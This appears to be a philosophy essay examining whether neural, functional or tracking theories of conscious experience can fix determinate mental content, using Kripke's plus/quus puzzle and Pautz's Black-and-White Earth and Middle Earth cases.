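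The same is true of neural facts. Thinking of plus and thinking of quus may well involve different brain states, as they might in Ann and Bea. But a difference between two states is not enough to make one of them determinately about plus. McGinn points out in *Difficulties with Indeterminacy* that Quine's thesis can be read as a claim about the relation between words and meanings. On this reading, the meanings are definite, but it is indeterminate which of them a given word expresses. An identity theorist who wants to go beyond Searle has to explain the corresponding relation between brain states and contents.

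Searle calls his view biological naturalism. He thinks that brain processes cause consciousness and that it is a biological feature of the brain, as digestion is of the stomach. But he also thinks that consciousness exists only from the point of view of someone who has it, and he rejects materialism in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. An identity theorist can therefore agree with him that Quine should have looked beyond behaviour, but she needs her own reasons for thinking that the missing facts are neural.

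### A brain in a vat and the number four

P is a property that Ann has by herself, whereas believing looks like a relation between a believer and what she believes. If Ann and Bob both believe that two plus two equals four, there is something they both believe, and Carl might doubt the same thing. On the standard view, this thing is a content, an abstract object like a number, and Ann, Bob and Carl each stand in a relation to it. Pautz finds the arguments for this view very strong. An identity theorist who accepts the view has to say what the belief relation is as well as what P is. She needs a physical relation that Ann bears to the content that two plus two equals four but not to the content that two quus two equals four.

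The usual candidates for the relation between a brain and what it thinks about involve the environment or behaviour, so an internalist can't use them. She thinks that a brain in a vat is thinking about the number four, roundness and pictures. It has never tracked a round thing or reached for one, so its relation to roundness can't consist in tracking or behaviour. She could deny that the brain is thinking about these things, but then she would give up the internalism that made the neural theory attractive.

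This leaves only the inside of the brain. It contains cells that fire at various rates and cause one another to fire, and perhaps sentences in an inner code, though nothing outside the brain can help give those sentences meaning. Pautz claims that no rule that works for every possible thinker leads from these facts to what a thinker is thinking about. He argues for this more fully in earlier work on sensory experience, but a simple example shows why it is plausible. Suppose a group of cells fires four times a second when Ann thinks of the number four, and someone proposes that firing *n* times a second represents the number *n*. The same cells are firing 240 times a minute. Nothing about them makes seconds the right unit, and if the rule used minutes instead, it would imply that Ann is thinking of 240.

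A pattern in the brain that mirrors arithmetic wouldn't settle whether Ann means addition or quus either. If her inner states combine as the small numbers do under addition, they also combine as the small numbers do under quus, because the two functions give the same results for those numbers.

The identity theorist might object that intrinsic properties do sometimes relate things to numbers. A brick with a mass of four kilograms bears a relation to the number four, and it would still have that mass if it were alone in the universe. But its mass is also 4,000 grams, so it bears a similar relation to 4,000. We choose the unit, and nobody thinks four is the brick's real number. If Ann's brain were related to contents only in this way, we could assign it plus-contents or quus-contents as we pleased. There would be no fact that she is thinking of plus rather than quus, and Determinacy would be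 false.

Pautz concludes that the identity theorist must treat the relation between thinker and content as primitive, with no account of it in other terms. She must also accept as a brute necessity that two people with the same neural properties bear this relation to the same contents. On this view, nothing more basic explains why M goes with plus, and we are just lucky that it doesn't go with quus. This is awkward for someone who wanted to avoid unexplained links between the brain and the mind. The general problem of brute necessities comes up again for views on which experience isn't physical.

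The problem also arises for visual perception, not just for arithmetic, where cognitive phenomenology is disputed. As Pautz notes, someone might hold that a neural property necessitates being visually aware of roundness. This awareness also seems to be a relation, here to a general property that a brain in a vat has never encountered, and the identity theorist would again have to say what physical relation it is.

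### Representing without a relation to a content

She may do better to deny that representing is a relation to a content. When you dance a waltz, you are just dancing in a certain way, not standing in a relation to a further object, the waltz, that would exist even if nobody danced. Perhaps when Ann judges that two plus two equals four, she is also just judging in a certain way, and the content of her judgement is that way of judging.

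Several phenomenal intentionalists hold views of roughly this kind. Mendelovici (2019), in *Reply to Philip Woodward's Review of The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, defends what she calls the aspect view, on which contents are features of mental states rather than separate things to which the states are related. Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, takes thinking to be a kind of experience and the contents of thoughts to be specific varieties of that experience, roughly as scarlet and crimson are varieties of red. According to Pautz, Kriegel is also drawn to a non-relational account and would reject abstract contents altogether.

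None of them uses the view to support the neural identity theory. Pitt recommends agnosticism about how experience is connected to the brain. He says we can't tell from the first person whether experience is physical, and that neither philosophy nor science has explained the connection. Kriegel prefers a tracking theory of consciousness to a neural one. But an identity theorist could adopt a non-relational view and so avoid the problem about Ann and the abstract content. The brain in the vat would no longer need a physical relation to the content that two plus two equals four, because there would be no such object to be related to.

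Pautz replies in a footnote that some mental relations remain. Suppose Ann thinks that there are four cups on a table. Her thought is accurate with respect to some concrete scenes and inaccurate with respect to others. A physicalist who doesn't want to treat this relation as primitive must say in physical terms when it holds. An internalist must also do this for a brain in a vat, which can have the same thought although no cup has ever affected it. The internalist still needs a rule that connects the inside of a brain to something outside it, which now includes tables and cups.

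Mendelovici has an account of accuracy, though she doesn't offer it as a physicalist one. Roughly, a mental state is true, or refers to something, when it matches something in the world, and matching counts as truth or reference because we at least implicitly take it to. For a state to represent a triangle, the triangle must have the "superficial character" of the state's content, meaning the features that make it the particular content it is. The state itself doesn't have to be triangular. Mendelovici holds that these features belong to the content, and that the content is an aspect of the mental state. An identity theorist who adopted this account and held that the aspect is a neural property would have to find a feature that firing neurons share with triangles. It is hard to think what such a feature could be for triangles or for groups of four cups.

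Accuracy can't determine whether Ann is judging with plus or quus in her simple sum, because the judgements that two plus two equals four and that two quus two equals four are both true whatever the scene is like. If M is a case of judging one and not the other, the difference has to lie in the way of judging itself. The identity theorist can say that M is the plus way of judging, but she can't yet say what about M makes it so.

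The identity theorist might hope to explain this piecemeal, by finding neural components for "two", "plus", "equals" and "four" and then the way the brain combines them. Mendelovici's remarks on structure give reason to doubt that this would work. The thought that Vera is happy has a content about Vera and a content about being happy as parts, and something must combine them into one thought. If it isn't itself a content, it's unclear how it could turn two contents into a single content that someone grasps. If it is a content, something else must combine it with the other two, and so on without end. Mendelovici used to think that a view like hers had to solve this puzzle, but she now thinks that a whole content can have others as parts without being merely an arrangement of them. That is a reasonable way to avoid the regress, but an identity theorist who follows her can't expect to work out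 the content of M from the contents of its components, and may have to accept a separate identity for each whole thought.

### Whether identities need explaining

The identity theorist may reply that identities don't need explaining. No mechanism connects water with H2O, because they are the same stuff. J. J. C. Smart argued similarly in 1959 that sensations are brain states, since otherwise we would need extra laws to connect the two, which the rest of science wouldn't explain. If judging that two plus two equals four is being in brain state M, there is likewise no point in asking why M goes with this judgement.

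This is a good reply to the charge of brute necessity. Most physicalists accept necessities that we can't know a priori. Pautz objects only to those that we can't derive from any more basic necessary truth. If M and the judgement are identical, we can derive the necessary connection between them from the identity, so it is no more brute than the connection between H2O and water.

But the identity theorist's reply that there is nothing to explain depends on the non-relational view, on which Ann's judging is nothing over and above her being in M. If judging is instead a relation to a content, identifying P with M specifies Ann's phenomenal character but doesn't explain why she stands in that relation. Similarly, identifying an intrinsic property of Ann doesn't by itself explain why she is taller than Bob, because that also depends on Bob. In that case we can complete the explanation, since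 Ann is taller than Bob if her height is greater than his. We have no comparable account of how M is related to plus.

The identity theorist then has to say why anyone should believe this identity and not another. A true identity needs no explanation, but we need reasons to believe it. Chemists had plenty of reasons to identify water with H2O, because the properties of H2O explain why water freezes, boils and dissolves salt as it does. But one could propose that M is judging that two plus two equals four, or that M is judging that two quus two equals four, and neither identity would need explanation if it were true. Both fit how Ann's cells fire, what she goes on to say, and her own report that she is thinking of plus. If the identity theorist prefers the plus proposal because addition is the simpler function, then simplicity is helping to determine what Ann is thinking, and Lewis or Fodor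 could try to appeal to it without mentioning experience.

An identity theorist can still consistently say that the plus identity is true, that the physical facts therefore fix what Ann means, and that we have no way of showing a sceptic that the identity is true. A sceptic who thinks there could be no fact about what Ann means would not allow this much. But this position will disappoint anyone who turned to phenomenal intentionality to find out how a thought could be about plus.

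### The same brain state on its own

Pautz also argues that M does not necessitate the thought at all, whether or not the link needs explaining. Suppose that M is a small bit of activity in whichever part of the brain is responsible for cognitive phenomenology. His argument then has three steps:

1. If P is M, and P necessitates thinking that two plus two equals four, then anyone in M is thinking that two plus two equals four.
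2. M could occur completely cut off from the rest of the brain, so that it had nothing to do with seeing groups of objects, counting them or picturing them.
3. Someone in whom M occurred in this way would not be thinking that two plus two equals four.

There is also a version in which M isn't isolated but has the wrong connections. In this version M might occur when someone puts two groups of five marbles together, and lead her to say "ten", so that it plays the part we would expect of the thought that five plus five equals ten. Pautz thinks it would be absurd to say that in either case M is still the thought that two plus two equals four. (He uses related cases, about a baby and two men called Charlie and Elmer, against every theory on which cognitive phenomenology fixes content.)

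An identity theorist could deny step 3 and insist that the isolated state is a thought about addition. People sometimes accept the corresponding claim about pain. A pain that made no difference to anything else in someone's mind would be strange, but not obviously impossible. The claim is much harder to accept for arithmetic, because we don't normally credit someone with a thought about addition unless she has some ability to count or add. Pautz himself thinks that such requirements apply only to thoughts and desires, not to sensory experience. So the identity theorist can't rely on the comparison with pain to make her answer plausible.

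It seems better for her to deny step 2. The neural identity theory doesn't require M to be small. M could be a property of most of Ann's brain, including the parts with which she counts, remembers sums and pictures groups of things, and still be intrinsic to her. M then couldn't be cut off from those parts, because it would include them. The brain in the vat could have this larger property too, so the internalist keeps the case she cares about.

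Enlarging M creates its own problem, though. Brains, like Quine's bushes, differ in their fine structure, so the more of Ann's brain M includes, the less likely it is that anyone else has exactly M. If content is as fine-grained as phenomenal character, and phenomenal character as fine-grained as M, then perhaps no two people ever judge exactly the same thing when they judge that two plus two equals four. Some phenomenal intentionalists already accept something like this for other thoughts, allowing that two people who say "Aristotle was smart" may differ slightly in narrow content. It is harder to accept for a simple sum, which seems to be the clearest example of something that everyone can believe alike. The identity theorist can avoid this result by describing M more abstractly, leaving out the particular cells and keeping only how counting, remembering and picturing affect one another.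 But then she no longer identifies Ann's experience with a particular kind of neural activity. She has a functional theory, on which what matters is what the inner states do, even if they do all of it inside Ann's head.

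## If phenomenal states are functional or tracking states

A functional theory identifies P (what it is like for Ann to judge that two plus two equals four) with being in some state that plays a certain part in her mental life. Counting two apples and then two more might typically cause the state, which might lead her to say "four", picture four things, and be surprised if a fifth turned up. Ann and Bob can share P although their brains differ in detail, and a stray burst of activity in an isolated patch of cells isn't P, because it plays no such part. Pautz rejects this theory as an account of cognitive phenomenology, but he agrees that it would explain why a baby who can't count couldn't have P.

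Identifying P with a functional property would also explain how P fixes content. Many philosophers, including Lewis and Fodor, already think that some functional property makes it the case that Ann is thinking that two plus two equals four. Call that property L, whatever it turns out to be. If P is L, then P fixes what Ann is thinking because L does, and no brute necessity has to connect the feel of the thought to its content.

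### Roles inside the head

An internalist will want L to consist only of relations among Ann's inner states, so that a brain in a vat could have it too. But such relations fit many assignments of content. Suppose a system accepts "a R c" whenever it accepts "a R b" and "b R c", and never accepts "a R b" together with "b R a". R might mean *is bigger than*, *is smaller than* or *is earlier than*, because the same steps are valid for all three relations. Adding more symbols may rule out one of these rivals. But the new symbols also get their meaning only from their connections inside the system, so a defender of the rival can try reinterpreting them too.

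Mendelovici and David Bourget argue that the trouble is general. A pure functional role theory appeals only to roles within the cognitive system, and they hold that no such theory predicts the determinate contents of our states. Woodward, reviewing Mendelovici's book in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, thinks they have proved something philosophers had long suspected. If they are right, adding that the roles are conscious doesn't help. If P is the inner role of Ann's state, and that role leaves open whether she means plus or quus, then P leaves it open too.

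Most functionalists also count a state's typical causes in the world and its effects on behaviour as part of its functional role. Schwarz argues in *Mental content and functional role* that this role seems to put severe constraints on the state's content. He gives the example of a desire for coffee, which it would be odd to attribute to you if the state always led you to choose tea over coffee. But severe constraints can still leave rival contents open, since a desire for coffee and a desire for undetached coffee parts would lead you to the same cup.

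Theories that add tracking relations to functional roles face a further objection from Mendelovici, which she calls the mismatch problem. According to the tracking theory that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* uses as an illustration, the red you see when you look at a tomato is a reflectance property, a way its surface reflects light, and you represent it because you are in a neural state with a history of tracking it. But when you attend to your experience, you seem to find a simple quality spread over the tomato that has nothing to do with reflectance. An ordinary tracking theorist can reply that introspection is a poor guide to what experience represents. A phenomenal intentionalist would find this reply harder to give, because her main reason for thinking that experience has determinate content was how it seems from the inside.

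Relations to the world also cost her internalism, because on a historical tracking theory Pautz's accidental, isolated brain has no experience at all.

### Kriegel's higher-order tracking theory

Uriah Kriegel defends a theory of this kind in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), though hesitantly and with its drawbacks in mind. He wants to hold both that conscious experience is the ultimate source of all aboutness and that aboutness is a natural phenomenon. He therefore needs a naturalistic account of conscious states and an explanation of how other states get their content from conscious ones.

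Kriegel starts from tracking, which, according to Pautz, he explains in Dretske's way: a state tracks a property if it has the function of indicating that property, as a petrol gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is left. On a first-order tracking theory, an inner state that tracks a cat is an experience of a cat. Kriegel thinks you also need a second state that tracks the first one as a state that tracks a cat. In a short review of *The Sources of Intentionality*, Maher explains the attraction: Kriegel thinks that the best theory of consciousness is the higher-order theory, on which a state is conscious when another state represents it in the right way, and that the most respectable naturalistic theory of representation is tracking. Together, these imply that a conscious state is one that another state tracks as tracking something.

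Orlando (2012), in a review also titled *The Sources of Intentionality*, explains that the second, higher-order state also determines what the experience is like, through what it tracks the first state as tracking. So if your first state tracked a fox, but the second tracked the first as tracking a cat, your experience would be as of a cat.

Kriegel adds that these properties are response-dependent, meaning that things have them because of how they affect us, roughly as a joke is funny because of how it affects its audience. This helps when one object appears in two ways, as Venus does when seen as Hesperus in the evening and as Phosphorus in the morning. The two experiences should have the same content if experience tracks only the planet, but their contents can differ if it tracks ways of appearing. Orlando doubts that this can work for thoughts about a particular object, which seem to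 be about the object itself and not about anything that appears in a certain way.

A state that isn't conscious, like your belief last night that grass is green, has a given content if it would lead an ideal interpreter, under ideal conditions and applying a principle of charity, to consciously ascribe that content to it. Consciousness is still the source of the state's content, because the interpreter's ascriptions are conscious thoughts.

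Kriegel sees a serious problem with the tracking part. You can have an experience as of an Escher triangle, a figure whose parts can't fit together in space. Nothing could be an Escher triangle, so there seems to be nothing for your state to track, or for another state to track it as tracking. Orlando replies that a tracking theorist could accept properties that nothing has, or could say that imaginary objects have them. But the theorist would then have to explain how a brain could track a property that has never affected it. Kriegel's other candidate is a non-relational theory, which handles the Escher triangle easily, but he thinks it can't be naturalistic. Maher quotes him as "torn" between the two, leaning "slightly, hesitantly, cringingly" towards tracking. It matters to a physicalist choosing a theory that Kriegel prefers tracking because it is naturalistic, not because it explains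 more about content.

### The same facts with a feel

Pautz's objection applies to Kriegel's theory and to any other theory that identifies P with a functional or tracking property. It relies on Leibniz's law, the principle that if *a* and *b* are the same thing, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*.

1. The phenomenal facts about Ann make it the case that she is thinking of plus.
2. Those phenomenal facts are functional facts, broadly understood to include facts about tracking.
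3. So functional facts make it the case that she is thinking of plus.

Leibniz's law doesn't license every substitution. You can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, because what you believe depends partly on how you think of him. But if you weigh Superman, you have weighed Clark Kent. Making something the case is like weighing in this respect. Ann might know that she has P and have no idea that she has L, but if P is L, then L does whatever P does. So the argument seems valid to me, and anyone who accepts the identity has to accept line 3.

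Graham, Horgan and Tienson can't accept line 3, because they think that the functional facts don't fix content. Kriegel can, but he then needs the same kind of explanation that Fodor and Lewis need. Pautz says this must be a general statement of the form "state S has content C if and only if S meets condition F", where F mentions only natural facts and the statement has no counterexamples. Everyone who has tried to produce one has had difficulty.

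Kriegel suggested to Pautz that identifying phenomenal states with functional or tracking states might give the phenomenal intentionalist an advantage here. But as Pautz points out, the phenomenal intentionalist believes in no facts that Fodor and Lewis don't. She differs only in thinking that some of those facts have a non-sensory feel, so any solution open to her is also open to them.

### Plus, foxes and causal chains

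To solve the quus problem, a tracking theorist has to say what makes Ann's state track addition rather than quaddition. Functions don't cause anything, so presumably her state tracks them through the heaps and numerals she deals with. But neither she nor her ancestors have dealt with numbers large enough for the two functions to differ. Adding a second state doesn't help, because it would have to track the first as a plus-tracker rather than a quus-tracker, and nothing in either state's past could have made that difference.

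The ideal interpreter can't provide the missing determinacy either. He gives content only to states that aren't conscious, and the content he gives comes from his own conscious thoughts. If his thoughts about addition are also indeterminate between plus and quus, he can't ascribe one rather than the other to anybody. Even if an ideal interpreter has no finite limits, as Kriegel might say, this wouldn't settle what Ann is thinking when she does the sum, because the content of her conscious judgement doesn't come from interpretation.

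A dualist would say that Ann's experience is a further fact with addition built into it. A functional or tracking theorist can't say this, because on that theory the experience is about addition only if the tracking and the functional role are already about addition. The theorist might appeal to Lewis's idea that, other things being equal, the right interpretation assigns more natural contents, and addition is more natural than quaddition. That may be a good answer, but Lewis gave it without mentioning the phenomenology of thought.

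The disjunction problem is the problem of explaining how a state can misrepresent. Suppose that cats usually cause one of your inner states, but a fox at dusk sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the state represents cats, so you are wrong about the fox. But if a state represents whatever causes it, yours represents cats-or-foxes-at-dusk, and you are right. Dretske would say that the state has the function of indicating cats. Fodor would say that foxes cause it only because cats do, whereas cats would still cause it even if foxes didn't. Philosophers still argue about whether either answer works.

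On a tracking theory, the fox's looking like a cat consists in your being in a state that tracks cats, or that another state tracks as tracking cats. So a phenomenal intentionalist who holds this theory can't show that the experience was of a cat by replying that the fox looked like one, since we wanted to know whether the state tracks cats or cats-or-foxes-at-dusk. The reply would settle the matter if the look were something over and above the tracking, but on this theory it isn't, which leaves the theorist with no standard of error independent of tracking.

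Kriegel's response-dependent properties may make misrepresentation even harder to explain. If your experience tracks only the property of appearing cat-like to people like you, a fox seen at dusk arguably has that property, so the experience isn't mistaken. Kriegel could say the experience is accurate only if the fox appears cat-like in normal light. But then he needs an account of which conditions are normal, as ordinary naturalists do when they say that a state represents what causes it in normal conditions.

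The distance problem arises because a cat affects your brain through a chain of causes. Light from the cat forms an image on your retina, and signals then travel along the optic nerve. Your inner state correlates with every link in this chain, so why does it represent the cat and not the retinal image? The tracking theorist can't answer by pointing out that your experience seems, from the inside, to present something out in the room. If presenting something out there consists in tracking, we still need a reason to say that the state tracks the cat. The higher-order state doesn't help, since it is another link inside your head and is equally compatible with your inner state tracking the cat or the retinal image.

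In the comments on Gualtiero Piccinini's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure*, a blog post about whether anyone has managed to naturalize content, Dan Ryder argues that an appeal to function can exclude Quine's rabbit parts. He thinks a visual system for keeping track of objects evolved to track objects and not their undetached parts, because the most natural causal explanation of its evolution is in terms of objects. In the same way, we say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. Ken Aizawa is not convinced that function settles such cases. A frog's eye might represent flies, because flies feed the frog, or it might represent moving black dots, because snapping at those is a good way to get flies.

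Ryder may be right. Even another participant who thinks these theories fail grants that their history of failure is not a very strong argument on its own. But neither philosopher needs to say anything about what it is like to be the frog, and whichever of them is right, the result will also apply to tracking theorists who think the frog feels nothing.

### Whether experience can pick out the right relation

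Even if the identity adds no facts, it might help us choose among the facts we already have. An inner state has one causal relation to cats, another to retinal images, and others to whatever helped its owner's ancestors survive. The phenomenal intentionalist can say that representation is whichever of these relations makes up conscious experience.

Kriegel's account of how we get the idea of intentionality gives this reply some support. He thinks we get it by noticing our own conscious states, somewhat as people got the idea of water from samples before they knew any chemistry. "Water" applies to whatever has the same nature as the samples. Similarly, "representation" would refer to whatever natural relation our conscious states bear to what they are about, and other things would represent only if they were suitably related to those states. A tracking relation that holds in a thermometer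 but not in a conscious perceiver wouldn't qualify. Maher points out that other philosophers start from different samples. Sellars, for example, thought we get the idea from familiarity with our own utterances. If he is right, consciousness has no special role in determining which relation we are talking about.

The reply helps most with the distance problem. When a friend walks towards you, her retinal image grows, but she doesn't look as if she is growing. So the character of your experience corresponds more closely to her size than to the size of the image. If we know that experience is the content-fixing relation, this is a reason to prefer a relation to people over a relation to retinal images, and it doesn't require deciding in advance what the experience is about. But in other cases, how things look may give some support to both a nearer and a farther candidate. Woodward describes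 looking at the corner of his office, where two white walls meet a white ceiling. The light falls differently on each surface, so he sees various shades, yet all three surfaces also look the same white.

But other naturalists can use this evidence too. Tracking theorists such as Dretske hold that what an experience represents determines what it is like, so they also expect the two to vary together. Someone who thinks that consciousness has nothing to do with content could still use the fact that you don't judge your friend to be growing. The evidence favours a physical relation to people whether or not one adds that this relation gives experience its character.

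The reply does not help with quus. Choosing between relations settles what a state is about only if each relation already connects the state with one thing rather than another. A relation to cats and a relation to retinal images each do this, so we only have to choose between them. But in Ann's case, every relation we have considered, except one that brings in naturalness, fits plus and quus equally well. If the relation that makes up her experience fits both, identifying it leaves her thought as indeterminate as before. If it does pick out plus, it would do so whether or not we knew that it makes up her experience.

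Still, the identity makes claims that could be false, so it is not a mere relabelling. Perceptual beliefs and early visual processing also track the environment, but Pautz points out that they are not experiences. If P were simply a matter of tracking, they would all have phenomenal character. Kriegel's second state is meant to exclude them, and whether it does is a substantive question about consciousness. But the second state adds only more tracking, and it is hard to see why a state that tracks a cat-tracker should be about cats more determinately than the cat-tracker is.

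So a functional theory of P might be an informative theory of consciousness, and might even help us recognise the relation that gives our perceptions their content. But it still needs a theory like Fodor's, Dretske's or Lewis's to explain how anything physical could be about plus and not quus. It also assumes that the physical relations that make up experience at least settle what the experience is like, but some thought experiments about perceivers on other planets suggest that tracking relations don't.

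## Whether physical facts settle which experience a subject has

Phenomenal fixing links what Ann's experience is like to what she is thinking, so if it were indeterminate whether she was having an experience of thinking of plus or of thinking of quus, it would be just as indeterminate which function she had in mind. A physicalist who wants experience to settle content therefore needs the physical facts to settle which experience Ann has, at least when the possible experiences go with different contents.

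Pautz (2017), in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, argues that physical facts don't settle which experience a subject has, at least if experience consists in tracking. He mostly discusses colour experiences, so his argument doesn't depend on cognitive phenomenology. On the theory he has in mind, colours are ways that surfaces reflect light, and a state that tracks a property makes you conscious of it only if the state is ready to influence your beliefs. Pautz thinks physicalists are more or less forced into a view of this kind. Someone who hallucinates a tomato is conscious of roundness, although nothing in front of her is round and her experience isn't a round patch in her brain. Her only physical relation to roundness seems to be that round things normally cause the state she is in. If we are conscious of shapes in this way, it would be odd if we were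 conscious of colours differently.

On this theory, two people's experiences differ if and only if the people are conscious of different properties, leaving aside complications such as blur. So any doubt about which colour someone is conscious of is also a doubt about what her experience is like.

### Black-and-White Earth

In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* (2021), Pautz imagines that Mary lives on a planet where every object has a black, grey or white shell around a smaller core. Black shells always contain red cores, grey shells contain reddish-orange ones, and white shells contain green ones. A very fast chemical process links the two colours, so changing the colour of either the shell or the core would change the colour of the other. Nobody can break the shells.

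Mary looks at a black rock with a red core. The red of the core causes the shell to be black, and the black of the shell affects the light, which puts her into a certain brain state. Her visual system is responding to both colours. Is her experience blackish or reddish? It can hardly be both, because such an experience is hard to imagine.

If it seems obvious to you that Mary sees black, that may be because you imagine looking at the rock yourself, with a visual system that evolved on Earth. A tracking theorist can't settle which colour Mary sees by asking how the rock would look to us. The theorist has to find something about Mary's relation to black that makes that relation, rather than her relation to red, a case of being conscious of a colour.

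Pautz doubts that the usual suggestions help. Black shells and red cores always occurred together, so responding to one was useful to Mary's ancestors exactly when responding to the other was, and biological function doesn't favour either. Behaviour doesn't either, because Mary will pick up the whole rock in any case. The case is a version of the distance problem, with the core as an extra link in the causal chain. A rule that favoured nearer causes would select the image on Mary's retina, not the shell. A rule that favoured more distant causes would work for an ordinary tomato, but here it would select the red core.

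A theorist could write a more specific rule, for example that we are conscious of the colour of whichever surface last reflected the light. The light that reaches Mary bounces off the shell and never touches the core. Pautz grants that Mary bears some relation, which he calls tracking-17, to black and not to red. But she also bears another relation, tracking-18, to red and not to black. Roughly, Mary tracks-18 a colour when she tracks-17 some other property that immediately depends on that colour, so the two relations differ by one causal step. The physical facts settle that Mary tracks-17 black and tracks-18 red, but they don't seem to settle which of these relations is being conscious of a colour.

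### Middle Earth

The other case adapts Gilbert Harman and Ned Block's story of Inverted Earth, a planet where things have different colours than on Earth but people's brain states are the same. Harry comes from Earth, and Sally comes from a planet where the sky is yellow but a giant lens turns its light blue before it reaches anyone's eyes. When Sally looks at her sky, she is in the same brain state, B, as Harry when he looks at ours. Tracking theorists such as Dretske and Michael Tye would say that B is an experience of blue in Harry and of yellow in Sally, because blue things normally caused B among his people and yellow things did among hers.

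Global warming drives two individuals to Middle Earth, a planet with no blue objects and no blue light. Their species evolved separately but happen to be similar enough to interbreed, and they have a son, Karl. He has no eyes, but his visual cortex is complete. One day it goes into state B by itself, and he has a colour hallucination. Is the hallucination bluish or yellowish?

Karl's own past doesn't help, because nothing coloured has ever put him into B. His ancestors' past supports both answers equally. Here are the answers for Mary and Karl:

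| Subject | If being conscious of a colour is | the subject is conscious of | and the experience is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | tracking-17 it | the black of the shell | blackish |
| Mary | tracking-18 it | the red of the core | reddish |
| Karl | being in a state that it normally caused in the father's population | blue | bluish |
| Karl | being in a state that it normally caused in the mother's population | yellow | yellowish |

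David Chalmers had earlier discussed someone who moves from one planet to another. According to Pautz, tracking theorists had a good answer to that case because they could appeal to biological function. An emigrant's brain states can keep the functions they had in her original population. But Karl comes from two populations, and B had a different function in each.

A tracking theorist might say that the two histories cancel out and Karl has no colour experience at all. This view is hard to apply to people of more mixed descent. It is hard to believe that a man would lack experiences of blue because one ancestor, ten generations back, came from Sally's planet. But if he does have them, there must be some proportion of ancestors from Sally's planet at which the experiences disappear, and it is hard to see what could make one proportion the right one.

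Saying that colours are really in the brain doesn't help either, because the same problem arises for shapes. Round things might normally have caused a certain brain state in the mother's population, while oval things caused the same state in the father's.

### Indeterminate experience or arbitrary identity

Pautz thinks the tracking theorist has only two options. One is to say that it is indeterminate which relation "conscious of" stands for, and therefore indeterminate what Karl's hallucination is like. It would be true that his experience is either bluish or yellowish, but there would be no fact about which. We readily accept this kind of indeterminacy in what words refer to. For example, if it is indeterminate whether "Bob's house" includes the garage, there is no fact about whether a fire in the garage was a fire in Bob's house.

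Indeterminacy about what an experience is like seems much worse. Pautz calls it incoherent. Karl's hallucination is vivid, so surely there is a fact about what it is like for him. But if it is indeterminate whether the hallucination is bluish, Karl can't know that it is, however carefully he attends to it, because there is no such fact to know.

"Incoherent" may be too strong, since Pautz doesn't derive a contradiction from the indeterminacy. Cian Dorr, who defends the kind of reductive physicalism that Pautz is attacking, suggested to him that the indeterminacy looks harmless once we describe the facts behind it, which are just that B had one history in Harry's population and another in Sally's. Pautz replies that there would still be no fact about whether the hallucination is bluish, which is absurd. They disagree about how far to trust our conviction that there must always be a fact about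 what an experience is like. That conviction is very strong, and phenomenal intentionalists can't easily dismiss it, since they rely on similar convictions about thought.

The other option is to say that being conscious of a colour is identical to tracking-17, and that nothing explains why it is this relation and not tracking-18. Pautz, borrowing Hilary Putnam's phrase, calls this a "surd metaphysical fact". There are so many physical relations that one of them is bound to give a definite answer in both cases. For Karl, it might be a relation that gives priority to the mother's population, so that his hallucination is yellowish. If awareness had been a relation that differed only in giving priority to the father's population, his hallucination would have been bluish.

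One such identity would be strange, and the theorist needs several that match. Nothing in how people use the word "conscious" seems to connect it with tracking-17 and not with tracking-18, so reference must also be identical with some oddly specific relation, and so must thinking about something. If these identities did not match exactly, Mary could be conscious of one property while thinking of another, and her thought "I am thinking about the same colour I am conscious of" would be false. Pautz compares this system of identities to Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness, on which the word "bald" has an exact cut-off that nobody will ever discover. He says nearly everyone rejects Williamson's theory because it makes the facts so arbitrary.

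Pautz also objects that consciousness would no longer stand out from other relations. Mary is fully aware of black and not at all aware of red, which seems an enormous difference. But if awareness is tracking-17, her relation to red is almost exactly like awareness. He imagines telling a friend that you are now in a state nearly identical to this morning's headache, but that there is no need to worry, because it isn't an experience.

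The similarity between the relations also raises a problem about reasons for belief. When Mary sees black, grey and white side by side, she has a reason to believe that black is more like grey than like white. She also tracks-18 red, reddish-orange and green. If this gives her a reason to believe that red is more like reddish-orange than like green, then she can know about colours that she has never seen or heard of. If it doesn't, then only one of two nearly identical relations justifies beliefs.

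A physicalist might answer that a single step sometimes matters a good deal. Parents have duties that grandparents lack, and we don't find this arbitrary, even though the two relations differ by only one step. This helps a little, but grandparents usually have weaker duties of the same sort, whereas Mary doesn't have even a faint awareness of red.

### Which property a phenomenal concept picks out

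Pautz's two cases target tracking theories. David Papineau, though sympathetic to physicalism, raises a more general worry about our concepts of experiences. In "Prospects for the Scientific Study of Phenomenal Consciousness", a chapter of his book *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), he argues that phenomenal concepts are vague and do not refer determinately to any specific material state. You form a phenomenal concept from an experience itself, roughly by feeling or imagining a pain and thinking "that experience".

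Papineau's *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* explains why such concepts are vague. To find out what pain is, scientists look for a material property that is present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they say they aren't. This rules out many candidates, such as neural activity that occurs only in stabbing pains, or activity that also occurs when people feel mere warmth. But suppose a property passes every such test. In human beings it will consist of carbon-based cells doing certain things. The way those cells affect one another is a further, more abstract property, which a silicon device could also have. Every person in pain has both properties, so no study of human beings can show which of them is pain.

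If we built a silicon double of a person and asked it whether a pinprick hurts, it would say yes, because its parts affect one another as ours do. That report is true if pain is the abstract property, but if pain is the carbon-based property, the double feels no pain and its words mean something else. We would therefore need to know what pain is before we could interpret the answer. Papineau also imagines discovering that men and women use different neurons to carry out the same pain computations. Women could then rely on other women's reports of pain, but they couldn't be sure that men were talking about the same feeling.

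Papineau finds a similar choice between properties that depend only on what is inside a person's skin and properties that also involve history or surroundings. Someone physically just like you but with a different history would say the same things about his experiences as you do about yours, whichever kind of property those experiences are. So his reports wouldn't help us choose between a neural theory and a tracking theory.

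Block raised a closely related question in his paper "The Harder Problem of Consciousness" (2002). He supposes that Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, is like us in the superficial functional organisation that ordinary psychology describes but physically very different. Block argues that we have no conception of what would be a good reason to believe that Data is conscious, or that he isn't. His problem is about what we could know, whereas Papineau concludes from the case of his silicon double that there is no hidden fact about whether pain is the carbon-based property or the abstract one, because nothing about our concept of pain makes it refer to one and not the other.

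Papineau's conclusion is milder than the claim that there is no fact about what Karl's hallucination is like. When you are in pain you have both properties, so it is true that you are in pain whichever one the concept refers to, and the only doubt is about whether the double is in pain.

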